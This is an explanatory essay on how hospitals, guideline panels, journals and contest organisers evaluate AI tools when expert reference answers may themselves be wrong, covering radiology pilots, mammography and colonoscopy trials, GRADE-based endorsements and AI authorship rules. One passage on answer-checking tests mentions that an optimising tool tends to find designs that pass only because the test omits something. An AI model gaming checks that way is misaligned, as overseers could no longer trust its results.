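Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied a large American hospital that faced this problem. For 11 months in 2019 they followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, who were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. They observed 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews. One tool estimated the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, one outlined brain tumours, one sorted chest X-rays by urgency and two looked for breast cancer.

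All five tools had impressive published results. The bone age tool had an AUC of 0.989, where 1 means a program separates two groups perfectly and 0.5 means it is guessing. The developers of both breast tools reported that their tools beat radiologists. The managers then ran pilots using answers from the hospital's own experts, and all five disappointed them.

Their first explanation was that the tools had learned from the wrong experts. Radiologists estimate bone age by matching the X-ray to pictures in an atlas, and different hospitals use different atlases. A tool could therefore agree closely with its developers' radiologists and poorly with this hospital's, without either group being wrong. For the chest tool, the managers decided that an enlarged heart would count as "normal". As the meetings went on, they began to doubt their own labels too, and one of them asked, "The standard we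 use is the radiologists' read, but is the radiologist right?"

For bone age and brain tumours, no further test could have established the correct answer. For breast cancer, a biopsy or years of follow-up could have, but these were expensive and often unavailable, and the hospital relied on one radiologist's opinion in most cases. This was a weaker standard than the developers of the breast tools had used, since they had biopsy results for at least some of their cases. The pilots therefore couldn't show whether those tools were bad or the radiologists were. The hospital left its decision on the two breast tools open and went ahead with the other three. The managers hoped that the tumour and bone age tools would improve on methods they already distrusted, and the chest tool only reordered the queue for radiologists who would still read every image.

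The pilots took place at one hospital with tools from 2019, so they provide little evidence about current software. The difficulty with the labels doesn't depend on the software's age, though. One failure was obvious without any labels, because the tumour tool had included half the patient's scalp in its output.

### Asking more experts

The obvious remedy is to have a panel of specialists supply the answers. If five specialists each get 90% of cases right and make their errors independently, the majority answer is right 99.1% of the time. The 98% accurate tool would score 97.2% against that majority, close to its true accuracy. Five readings cost about five times as much as one, but panels are so common because an evaluator can get the readings within weeks.

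The calculation depends heavily on the specialists' errors being independent. Suppose half of each specialist's errors fall on X-rays that would mislead any specialist, because the fracture doesn't show or because they all learned the same wrong rule. Then no panel, however large, can be right more than 95% of the time, and the tool is again more accurate than the panel.

Breast screening gives an idea of how large this shared blind spot can be. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, collected 119 mammograms from Swiss women who were diagnosed with cancer after a clear screening result. Radiologists who re-examined the images found visible signs of cancer in 37 and none in the other 82. A panel of any size would have called those 82 images clear. Some of these cancers may have grown after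 the scan, in which case "clear" was a fair reading, but the panel cannot tell which ones.

Panels also struggle when experts disagree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that everyone then scores low against the majority label, and a weak system can look as good as an expert. If the experts split evenly, the majority label is little better than a coin toss, so an expert and a random guesser will both match it about half the time. The paper recommends collecting several opinions on each case and reporting accuracy separately for cases where the experts agreed and cases where they didn't.

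Replacing the experts with AI models makes the same problem worse. *False Confidence* (2026) describes a program that outlines the bones of the neck. The same predictions scored 0.897 out of 1 against experts' outlines and 0.973 against another program's outlines. The second score was higher because the two programs had learned partly from the same expert labels and shared mistakes. A panel of models from different companies is not much safer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.44 between the errors of six leading models when they judged answers. By the standard formula for k votes with average correlation ρ, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), six such judges are worth about 1.9 independent ones.

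### Waiting for the outcome

Evaluators can learn the correct answer to some questions by waiting. If a woman whose mammogram looked clear develops breast cancer in the next two years, a cancer registry will record it, whether a radiologist or an AI read the scan. Doctors call cancers that are found between screening rounds interval cancers.

The Swedish MASAI trial used the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, as its main outcome. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program determined whether one radiologist or two would read it and helped them detect cancers. The trial tested radiologists working with the program, so it does not show how the program would do alone.

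In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided beforehand to accept AI support if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, and the upper limit of the interval is just inside that margin. The result is good evidence that AI-supported reading is not much worse than standard reading, but it does not establish that it is better. Gommers acknowledged in comments reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was too small for that. By the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing two tools, confirming a difference this small would take about 590,000 women in each group, some eleven times as many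 as MASAI had.

Other results favoured AI support more clearly. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. However, sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, 6.4 out of 6.4 + 1.55, so it can rise even if the extra cancers are harmless. If all 1.4 extra cancers had been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. The position paper argues that the extra cancers were mostly small, invasive and confined to the breast, which suggests real benefit. That may well be right, but small cancers that haven't spread are also the most likely to be harmless.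 The interval cancer rate is better evidence because finding harmless cancers cannot lower it.

This standard cost a trial of over 100,000 women and took almost five years from the first enrolment to publication. Quicker measures came first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which could report how many cancers screening had found but had to leave open how many it had missed. (Cancers found is a surrogate outcome, as polyps found is in colonoscopy.)

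A new version of the program that MASAI used became available for clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's main result. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 117,709 old Norwegian mammography examinations. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of the 200 interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found at screening, against 45.0% for the old version. By this measure, the new version is clearly better when judged against the radiologists' findings, but no better when judged against the cancers found later.

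Larsen and colleagues' data also include 3,071 women whom radiologists had called back for what proved to be a false alarm. The new version gave the highest score to 31.4% of them, and the old version to 25.2%. This may be because the new version had become more like a radiologist, including when radiologists are wrong. The study wasn't designed to test this, and 200 interval cancers are too few to rule out a modest gain.

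Forecasts can easily be scored against what happens, without relying on anyone's opinion, but a forecast about 2050 can't be scored before then. Outcomes are harder to use as a check when people act on the forecast. If a program predicts that a patient will deteriorate and her doctors treat her in time, her recovery doesn't show that the program was wrong.

### Measuring directly, or checking the answer

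AI developers call their reference standards "ground truth". *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* traces the term to remote sensing in the 1960s, where it meant measurements made on the ground, as opposed to interpretations of pictures taken from far away. Developers now often use it for interpretations, such as a radiologist's reading of an image.

Direct measurement is the best standard where it exists, because it doesn't depend on how well anyone reads images. The IDx-DR trial used cross-sectional scans to detect swelling that no reader could have seen in photographs. A biopsy can settle within days whether a lump is cancer, although a pathologist still has to interpret the tissue. But biopsies are invasive, so doctors take them only from patients who already look suspicious. They don't biopsy thousands of women with clear scans to find out how many cancers the program missed.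 Bone age can't be measured directly, because it is defined by comparison with an atlas.

This makes some answers much easier to check than others. A biopsy can test a reported tumour within a week, but confirming that there is no tumour may take two years. Negative results are slow to test, and no clinician checks them when they come from ChestLink or IDx-DR.

Other fields have problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, and there the checker doesn't need to be as good as the tool. Anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm a factorisation, and a computer can check a formal proof. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) suggests building tests of AI systems on this principle, because a conventional answer key is "capped at its author". An engineer might ask for a bracket that carries a given load and weighs as little as possible. An automatic test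 decides whether the bracket holds. If it does, the score is

s = log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)

where J is the weight of the new bracket, J_base that of an ordinary one and J_ref that of the best known design. (The paper also limits scores to between 0 and 3.) With an ordinary bracket of 500 grams and a best design of 400, a bracket of 320 grams would score 2. An evaluator who had only the 400-gram design as an answer key could not have recognised it as an improvement.

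Running such a check takes minutes, but writing a good one is difficult. A tool that searches hard for lighter brackets will tend to find designs that pass only because the test leaves something out, such as corrosion or repeated loading. The paper therefore requires tests that resist tampering. Reports and similar work have no such test, as the paper acknowledges, and neither do most diagnoses.

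### Criteria written by experts and applied by AI

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) take the standard from experts but have an AI do the marking. Most of the team is from Forum AI, which builds such evaluations, and their first subject is how chatbots handle news. Senior experts explained their judgements of real chatbot answers in interviews, and the team turned the explanations into written rules, for example for sorting cited sources into six types and flagging outlets under state control. Other experts independently applied the rules to the same answers, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The team then adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the experts' labels.

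Two experts labelled sources the judge had not seen. They agreed well on source type (Krippendorff's α of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less well on state control (0.69). The judge's F1 scores against the experts' settled labels, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were 0.81 for type and 0.97 for state control. The experts' α was 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral, and the judge's F1 was 0.86. The experts' α on which way a biased answer leaned was just below the team's minimum of 0.67.

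The team also asked two AI coding agents to design a marking scheme without the experts' rules. The agents agreed with the experts on which sources were bad far less than the guided judge did (0.03 and 0.30 against 0.79, where 0 is chance). Goldfarb and colleagues take this as evidence that capability alone cannot replace expert reasoning. But the test measured agreement with the experts' own definition of "bad", and the agents never saw the experts' labels, so the result mainly shows that they did not guess that definition. An agent with better judgement than the panel would also have lost marks for disagreeing with it, as the 98% tool did.

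Whether this matters depends on the question. It is partly up to people to decide whether a state broadcaster counts as an acceptable source, or what a neutral answer to a loaded question looks like, much as the hospital managers decided that an enlarged heart would count as normal. Experts can keep setting such standards however capable the AI becomes, although one might ask why these experts and not others. The team concedes that a different panel might have set different targets. But the panel can be wrong about whether a cited claim is true.

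Under this method, the AI judge cannot correct such a mistake, because the team sets the rules first and then adjusts only the judge. This also prevents the AI from quietly rewriting the standard. In the physics audit, by contrast, the models' apparent failures led experts to correct the answer key. An institution that allows this will have a better standard, but its experts will be reading the AI's answer while they decide whether their own was wrong, and some will defer to it.

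### What a certifier needs to control

When an AI tool outperforms a certifier's experts, the certifier can still check the tool's answers if it controls a source of correct answers that doesn't depend on those experts. For a tool that detects cancer, this could be a registry of cancer diagnoses. For a tool that predicts the strength of a metal bracket, it could be a laboratory that loads the bracket until it breaks. The certifier needs to control the source because a manufacturer that collects the outcomes itself can choose which ones to report. If expert opinion is the certifier's only standard for a factual question, it can reject a tool that disagrees with its experts, but it can't tell whether the tool is wrong or has improved on their judgment. It can then either limit the tool to its experts' level or approve it on trust.

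A certifier doesn't need to check every case against the source of truth. In the fracture example, it could take 20 of the 116 disagreements at random and order a CT scan for each. If the specialist and the tool were equally accurate, the chance of the tool being right in 17 or more of them would be about one in 800, so that result would be strong evidence that the tool is better. Finding cases that both got wrong would require scanning some patients on whom they agreed. A board that judges bone age could also sample 20 disagreements, but it could check them only by asking another radiologist.

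## How guideline bodies decide whether to endorse an AI tool

Guideline bodies such as medical societies, public health agencies and expert panels endorse an AI tool when they judge that its benefits outweigh its burdens for a given group of patients. Regulators mostly don't make this judgment. It requires more than knowing how accurate the tool is, because a very sensitive program may find disease that would never have harmed anyone, and every extra finding brings follow-up appointments, worry and expense.

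An endorsement also changes what counts as normal practice. Approval lets a hospital buy a tool, but once a respected body recommends it, doctors who leave it switched off may have to justify that choice to colleagues and insurers, and possibly in court. Guideline bodies can decline to endorse what a regulator has approved. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England, assessed ten AI products that help doctors find polyps, small growths in the bowel. Eight already had the CE mark. NICE's committee accepted only six for ordinary NHS funding (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps*, 2026).

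### How GRADE works

Many large guideline bodies use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. For each outcome, the panel rates its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at "high", and the panel lowers the rating if the trials were badly run, had inconsistent results, included too few patients or did not measure what matters to patients. The panel then weighs benefits against burdens and makes a strong or a weak recommendation. A strong recommendation means that the panel expects nearly all informed patients to want the treatment. A weak one means that many would want it and many would not, so doctor and patient should decide together. A panel can therefore make a weak recommendation from high-certainty evidence if the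 benefits and burdens are nearly equal.

### One body of evidence and three recommendations

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and removes the polyps she finds. Most bowel cancers develop from polyps, often from a type called adenomas. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video, and the endoscopist decides what to remove. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

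By early 2025 researchers had tested such software in 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients, but none of the trials had measured how many patients later developed cancer. Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, therefore simulated ten years in the lives of 100,000 people aged 60 to 69 who had a screening colonoscopy. The model combined the trials' detection rates with an observational estimate of how much cancer risk falls when an endoscopist finds more adenomas. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) used both kinds of evidence in a position statement by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. The main results were these:

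| Outcome | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found (trials) | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Patients with an advanced growth found (trials) | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Patients with a non-neoplastic polyp found, the kind that doesn't turn into cancer (trials) | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Bowel cancers in ten years, per 100,000 people (simulation) | 824 | 713 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer in ten years, per 100,000 people (simulation) | about 150 | about 130 |
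| People sent for surveillance colonoscopy, per 100,000 (simulation) | 26,453 | 32,819 |

In the simulation, the software prevented 111 cancers and led to 6,366 more people being sent for surveillance, the repeat colonoscopies that doctors recommend after removing certain polyps. That is about 57 people per cancer prevented and roughly 320 per death prevented. The number of procedures could be higher because some people need more than one repeat. The estimate of benefit is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 430 fewer cancers to 210 more. Software that marks polyps is very unlikely to cause cancer, so the upper end mostly means that the benefit could be zero.

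In March 2025 three bodies published advice on this evidence. ESGE weakly recommended the software. Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, weakly recommended against routine use, for a panel that the medical journal The BMJ set up with the guideline foundation MAGIC. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation either way. Sultan (2025), in *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*, gave very low certainty about the critical outcomes as a main reason, along with the extra surveillance and cost. The bodies also graded the simulation differently. Hassan and colleagues rated all its outcomes as low certainty, whereas the ESGE table lists very low certainty for cancers and low certainty for deaths.

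ESGE has published the most detail about how it decided. It invited its members to apply for a panel, and 94 did. It chose 23, of whom 20 could vote because they had no financial ties to makers of such software. The panel met online on 17 December 2024 and voted anonymously the next day, choosing between two prepared texts. One eligible member did not vote, and the result was 13 to 6. The panel had agreed in advance that its recommendation would be weak whichever text won.

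The published statement also contains two errors. The text gives bowel cancer deaths as 15 per 10,000 patients with the software and 13 without it, but the same sentence reports two fewer deaths with the software. The table has the correct figures, 13 with the software and 15 without. The discussion section also mentions nine fewer cancers per 10,000, while the table has eleven. Neither error would have changed the vote, but all 23 panel members are authors of the statement, and apparently none of them noticed the reversed death figures.

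### Why the panels split

*Same evidence but different recommendations* (2025), a letter in the journal that published the ESGE statement, attributes the disagreement to uncertain data, different values and the choice of panel members. The ESGE panel had only clinicians. The BMJ panel had three patient partners, 11 healthcare providers and seven methodologists (specialists in weighing evidence). The AGA panel had clinicians and methodologists but no patients.

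Endoscopists who know a tool well may plausibly like it more than patients and methodologists do, and ESGE required its panel members to be familiar with the software. But three panels are too few to separate the effect of membership from their other differences. Their questions differed slightly, because the BMJ panel also considered people having a colonoscopy for symptoms and ESGE did not. The panels also overlapped, since Shahnaz Sultan led the AGA guideline and was an author of both the BMJ guideline and the simulation, so one person contributed to two different conclusions.

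Chance may also have affected the result. If endoscopists were evenly divided, a random panel of 19 would split at least as unevenly as 13 to 6 about one time in six. The result would have reversed if four members had changed their votes. The voting rule mattered too. The *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* required more than 80% agreement to adopt a statement, so ESGE's 68% would have fallen short.

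The two texts ESGE members chose between contain almost the same facts. Both describe the benefits as uncertain and mention more frequent surveillance, anxiety and overdiagnosis (finding growths that would never have caused trouble). They differ on whether most well-informed patients would want the software, and on whether the panel values possibly avoiding cancer more than avoiding these burdens.

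This difference can be expressed as w, the largest number of extra people a panel would send for surveillance to prevent one cancer. The panel should recommend the software if w is greater than 6,366 divided by the number of cancers prevented per 100,000 people. A panel with w = 100 would need about 64 prevented cancers, and a panel with w = 30 would need about 212. The simulation's estimate of 111 is between these figures, so the two panels would disagree even if both accepted it. Two panels with the same w could also disagree if one thought the true benefit was close to zero.

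None of the panels stated a w, and there was little evidence for choosing one. A review for the BMJ panel had found that patients value lower mortality and worry about anxiety, overdiagnosis and more surveillance. But according to Bretthauer and colleagues, the BMJ panel found no relevant studies of what patients think about this particular software, so both panels inferred patients' views. Their recommendations are partly forecasts of what informed patients would choose, which a survey could have tested.

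The disagreement is also smaller in practice than the headlines suggest. A weak recommendation in either direction leaves room for patients to choose, and the BMJ panel accepted that individual decisions might be appropriate where a hospital already has the software. Larry Kim, then the AGA's president-elect, told GI & Hepatology News that his group's doctors could use one such system for selected patients in their affiliated hospitals, but that the group had decided not to install it in its own endoscopy centres (article also carried by The Hospitalist, 2025). A weak recommendation is little help to a clinic deciding whether to buy the software, because the clinic has to decide for all its patients at once.

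### Assumptions behind the numbers

The simulation stopped after ten years. Adenomas usually take many years to become cancers, so this window probably captures much of the extra surveillance but only part of the benefit. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* describes an American model from 2023 that followed people from age 45 until they died or reached 100. When the software improved every endoscopist's detection rate, it prevented 79 cancers and 34 deaths per 10,000 people, compared with 11 and 2 in the ten-year simulation. But a lifetime model has to extrapolate much further, and it also assumes that finding more adenomas prevents more cancers. Choosing ten years is partly a judgement about how far to trust such extrapolation.

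The burden depends on rules that guideline bodies write. *The Impacts of Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Polyps on Subsequent Colonoscopy Surveillance* (Lui, Liu and colleagues, 2023) projected the effect of the software on patients who had already had a colonoscopy. Under American rules on when to repeat the examination, 19.1% of patients would have had to return sooner, compared with 1.9% under European rules. If societies decided that people with one or two tiny adenomas could wait as long as everyone else, much of the burden might disappear without any change to the software.

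Some countries offer a colonoscopy only to people whose stool test is positive. When Hassan and colleagues simulated this kind of programme, the software prevented only 50 cancers per 100,000 people, but it sent only 819 more people for surveillance, because over half would have had surveillance anyway. About 16 more people would have surveillance for each cancer prevented, instead of 57. The benefit could again be zero, but someone who thought 57 too many might well accept 16. ESGE made one recommendation for both kinds of programme.

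### Finding polyps and preventing cancer

The adenoma detection rate is a surrogate outcome, so the case for the software depends on how well that rate predicts cancer prevention. Patients of endoscopists who find more adenomas do get fewer bowel cancers. But the clinical experts who advised NICE said that researchers established this link before AI came into use, and that it probably reflects better technique. An endoscopist who inspects the bowel more carefully sees more of its surface. Software can only mark what the camera already shows, so a rise in detection from software might prevent fewer cancers than the same rise from better technique.

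The kind of polyp detected matters too. NICE found that the extra adenomas the software detects are mostly small, and one expert estimated that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 millimetres become cancers. The NICE committee's estimates for advanced adenomas and for sessile serrated lesions, which are hard to see and can also become cancerous, tended to favour the software but weren't statistically significant for any product. The detection rate also counts each patient only once, so an endoscopist who finds one of four adenomas scores the same as one who finds all four.

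More trials of the same kind don't help much. *Challenges with developing trustworthy, living clinical practice guidelines on artificial intelligence technologies* (Foroutan, Sultan and colleagues) reported that the BMJ panel suggested against the software on the basis of 22 trials. By the final guideline the number of trials had doubled, but the recommendation stayed the same because the new trials did not count cancers either.

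The surrogate, the adenoma detection rate, is also a target for doctors. Ahmed, Le Breton and Berzin (2026) report that professional societies recently raised the target from 25% to 35%. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 30% of patients would reach about 36% with the software if her rate rose by the trials' average relative increase of 21%. Whether or not the software prevented any cancers, she would have a good reason to use it, and a hospital that tracked only detection rates would see an improvement.

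The surrogate still has some value. Small adenomas can grow, and the AGA panel's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* calls the detection rate an important surrogate outcome. Bodies that insisted on cancer data would have to wait years for it, and by then the software studied might no longer be sold.

### What has happened since March 2025

NICE published its guidance a year later and took a middle course. Hospitals in England may use the six products for four years while the makers collect evidence, including how often patients develop cancer after a colonoscopy. The makers must pay for this work, and NICE will check on them annually and may withdraw the guidance if they don't do it. The products are for use only alongside an endoscopist. NICE excludes people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome (an inherited condition that raises cancer risk) because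 most trials had left them out. Nearly all the modelled products looked cheaper and slightly better than ordinary colonoscopy, but each had only about a 50% chance of being cost effective.

In the simulation, software cut cancers found after a colonoscopy from 34 to 23 per 10,000 people over ten years. By the formula used earlier for comparing two tools, a study would need about 37,000 people per group, followed for ten years, to have an 80% chance of confirming this reduction. A four-year study would need considerably more, because fewer cancers would have appeared by then. A national health service has enough patients for that, if the makers cooperate and the records are good.

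The American body, the AGA, has been slower to revise its position. It planned an update within one to two years and told clinicians that they need not feel obliged to use the software in the meantime. Sultan told GI & Hepatology News that newer versions might find more of the clinically important polyps. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy*, a review from September 2026, says current guidance still makes no definitive recommendation for or against routine use. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* reports that the Czech gastroenterology society does not yet accept AI as a standard part of diagnostic colonoscopy and would prefer it to be used in research or in training new endoscopists.

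### Endorsements that let software replace a reader

The panels disagreed about polyp software, which only assists an endoscopist. Other bodies have endorsed software that does a human reader's job alone, on evidence that GRADE rates no higher. In March 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that programmes screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis may use software in place of human readers to interpret digital chest X-rays. The recommendation was conditional, which in GRADE means the same as weak, and the certainty of the evidence was low.

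The decision is easier to understand if we consider what would happen without the software. Many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have too few radiologists, so X-rays may be read after a long delay or not at all. A false alarm is also fairly easy to correct, because the person then has a sputum test for the bacterium. Since that test doesn't depend on anyone's skill at reading X-rays, evaluators can also use it to measure the software's accuracy. A false "normal" is more serious because the person may go home with an infectious disease.

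The software gives each X-ray a score, and the programme has to choose the score above which people get a sputum test. A lower cut-off finds more cases but uses more tests. WHO left that choice to national programmes, which know their budgets and how common tuberculosis is among the people they screen. A country with few test cartridges can responsibly set a higher cut-off than its neighbour for the same software.

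The American Diabetes Association's endorsement of retinal screening software follows similar reasoning, since it also aims to improve access to screening. Without the software, the woman who had her eyes photographed at her family doctor's practice might have been referred to an eye clinic and never gone. The association grades the recommendation B on a scale from A to C, with a separate E for expert opinion. Patients who need a full examination still go to an eye specialist, so the software replaces only the person who reads the photograph.

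Colonoscopy is a harder case for endorsement because the alternative is already good. The patient gets a trained endoscopist with or without the software, so the benefit is only what the software adds to her work, and the burden falls on people who would otherwise have needed no follow-up. Software that assists an expert has to improve on the expert in a way that matters to patients, whereas software that replaces a scarce reader can be worth having even if it is no better than that reader.

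### A test that no specialist could perform

In 2024 the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres whose guidelines many oncologists and insurers follow, added the ArteraAI Prostate Test to its guideline on prostate cancer. The software analyses digital images of a man's biopsy together with a few clinical facts. Among other things, it predicts whether a man having radiotherapy will also benefit from hormone treatment. Pathologists can grade the same biopsy, but they have no established way to tell from it whether hormone treatment will help.

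The evidence for this use came from a trial that had ended years earlier, in which investigators randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone treatment and kept their biopsy slides. *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt et al., 2023) reports the results of running the software on slides from 1,594 of these men. The software marked about a third of them as likely to benefit from hormone treatment. In that group, the treatment cut the rate of spread to distant parts of the body by about two thirds. It made no clear difference among the other men. Artera, which makes the test, was involved in the study.

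In this case the patients' outcomes were already known when the software was written, so the guideline panel did not have to wait ten years or rely on a surrogate as weak as the number of polyps found. Other tools could be tested on stored samples in the same way, if someone kept the samples and recorded what happened to the patients. The method's weakness is that the evidence comes from the patients and treatments of the time, and radiotherapy has changed since.

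Even so, the prediction alone doesn't determine whether a man should have hormone treatment, which can cause hot flushes, fatigue and loss of sexual function. Men differ in how large a reduction in the risk of spread they would want before accepting these side effects.

### A product, a version or a whole class

The three colonoscopy bodies made their recommendations for polyp-detection software in general. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026), the evidence review behind the NICE guidance, analysed each product separately because each has its own algorithm. In randomised trials, the relative improvement in adenoma detection ranged from 2% to 36%. It was not statistically significant for two products, but these had fewer studies and may be under-tested. The 2026 review of bowel cancer tools describes two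 statistical comparisons of 48 trials each. One found that two of the products improved detection of sessile serrated lesions, and the other found no significant improvement for any product.

When a guideline body recommends a whole class of AI tools, an untested newcomer can benefit from its competitors' trials. NICE avoids this by naming products. Its list changed while the committee was working, from five products in the draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2025), to six in the final guidance. But NICE gives only product names, not version numbers, so a maker could in principle replace the algorithm and keep its place on the list.

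The WHO recommendation covers a class of products, but its experts reviewed three, whose makers have since released new versions. The diabetes association lets the FDA determine which products its endorsement covers, so later products are included without further review by its committee. If the FDA lowered its requirements, the association would be recommending weaker products without having decided to.

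Endorsements also differ in how they end. The BMJ panel has promised to update its guideline if new trials substantially change its conclusions, the AGA planned to look again after a year or two, and the diabetes association reissues its standards every year. All three recommendations can survive if nobody produces new evidence, but NICE's guidance can lapse if the makers fail to collect data. NICE's rule seems safer for software that changes often, though it gives an advantage to large companies that can afford four years of studies.

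### How much of the work is a value judgement

Kim said of the colonoscopy split that when the evidence for a benefit is uncertain, "underlying values are critical". If that is right, a panel may have a job that better software cannot take over. An AI might estimate the number of cancers prevented far more precisely than the simulation did, but someone would still have to decide whether preventing one cancer justifies sending 57 people back for colonoscopy.

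Part of this apparent value judgement is a factual question, though, because both the European and the British panel claimed to be predicting what informed patients would choose. Researchers could test this by showing a few thousand patients the figures and surveying their choices. In time, an AI might predict those choices better than a panel of endoscopists can. A panel that relied on such a survey would be reporting patients' values rather than its own, which is probably what most patients would want.

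Other parts are harder to delegate. When a health service pays for a colonoscopy, people other than the patient bear the cost, so asking patients isn't enough. NICE handles this by setting a range of acceptable costs in advance, usually £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of life in good health. The range is disputable, but it applies to both drugs and software, and outsiders can see when NICE departs from it.

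A panel's values also matter less as the evidence gets stronger. If polyp software halved the number of cancers in the simulation without sending more people for surveillance than it does now, it would send about 15 people for surveillance per cancer prevented, and fewer panel members would object. A very good tool might get almost unanimous endorsement. Decisions would be closer for tools with small benefits, or tools whose benefits and burdens fall on different people.

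Makers also build some value judgements into their products before any panel meets. A tuberculosis programme can choose its own cut-off score, but users of the retinal program cannot, because its maker has fixed how many missed cases to accept in return for fewer needless referrals. The diabetes association's committee could only accept or reject that balance, and the same is true of family doctors.

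## How journals, prize committees and agencies vouch for AI-derived findings

A guideline panel recommends a tool that many clinicians will use, while scientific institutions more often vouch for a single finding, such as a theorem or a drug trial result, that other people then build on. When an AI system produced the finding, the institution has to decide what it can test and whose name should go on the work.

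### What an author attests

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions for authorship. Authors must contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data, draft the text or review it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. Chatbots fail the last condition because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Researchers may use AI if they disclose how. ICMJE (2026) announced a new section on AI in January, and under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* "humans are ultimately responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy" of anything AI helped to write.

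Springer Nature (*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*) and Cambridge University Press (*Preparing your materials*) both refuse to accept AI as an author because authorship carries accountability. According to *Springer Nature Journal Policies*, a summary from August 2026, Springer Nature also forbids delegating peer review to a language model or using one for the core reasoning of a study "without disclosure". An author can therefore apparently submit a finding whose reasoning came from a machine, as long as they disclose it. The ban on AI authorship needs only the practical premise that somebody must reply when a reader finds a mistake, not the view, held by some philosophers, that only an agent who can answer for a claim can testify to it.

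Authors who sign such a paper make two different promises. Under the fourth ICMJE condition, they agree to make sure that questions about accuracy "are appropriately investigated and resolved", which they can do even if they could not have produced the finding themselves. The new section on AI also makes them responsible for the accuracy itself. Authors who cannot follow the AI's analysis can honestly promise this only if they have another way to test the result, such as repeating the experiment.

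Authors have long relied on work they could not do themselves. ICMJE asks them to have confidence in their co-authors' integrity and to know who is responsible for which part. In the 99-author physics paper that Hardwig discussed, any author could in principle have named the colleague responsible for a particular measurement. No colleague is responsible for the part an AI did, so the human authors are responsible for all of it, including what they understand least.

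ICMJE's authorship conditions can leave a paper with no eligible author. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to find a new drug target, and the system designs the analysis, runs it on public data and writes the paper. If she only reads and approves it, she probably fails the first condition, since ICMJE does not count general supervision as authorship. The AI cannot be an author either. She would sign anyway, and the journal would probably never find out that she did not qualify, because ICMJE leaves it to authors to determine who does. Readers would know whom to contact about the paper, but not how much of it she had checked.

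### Who marked the olympiad proofs

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems, for 35 points out of 42. OpenAI had chosen three former medallists to mark the proofs, and they agreed on the score. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for its model, but the contest's coordinators had marked those proofs by the criteria they used for the students.

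The threshold for a gold medal that year was exactly 35, so a single lost point would have meant silver. The coordinators use an unpublished marking scheme to decide how many points to deduct for an incomplete step. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind argued that nobody could claim a medal without marking by that scheme. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is fair. OpenAI published its proofs, so other mathematicians could look for gaps, and the choice of markers doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. That choice matters most for proofs that are nearly right, and for readers who can't follow the mathematics and must judge the markers instead.

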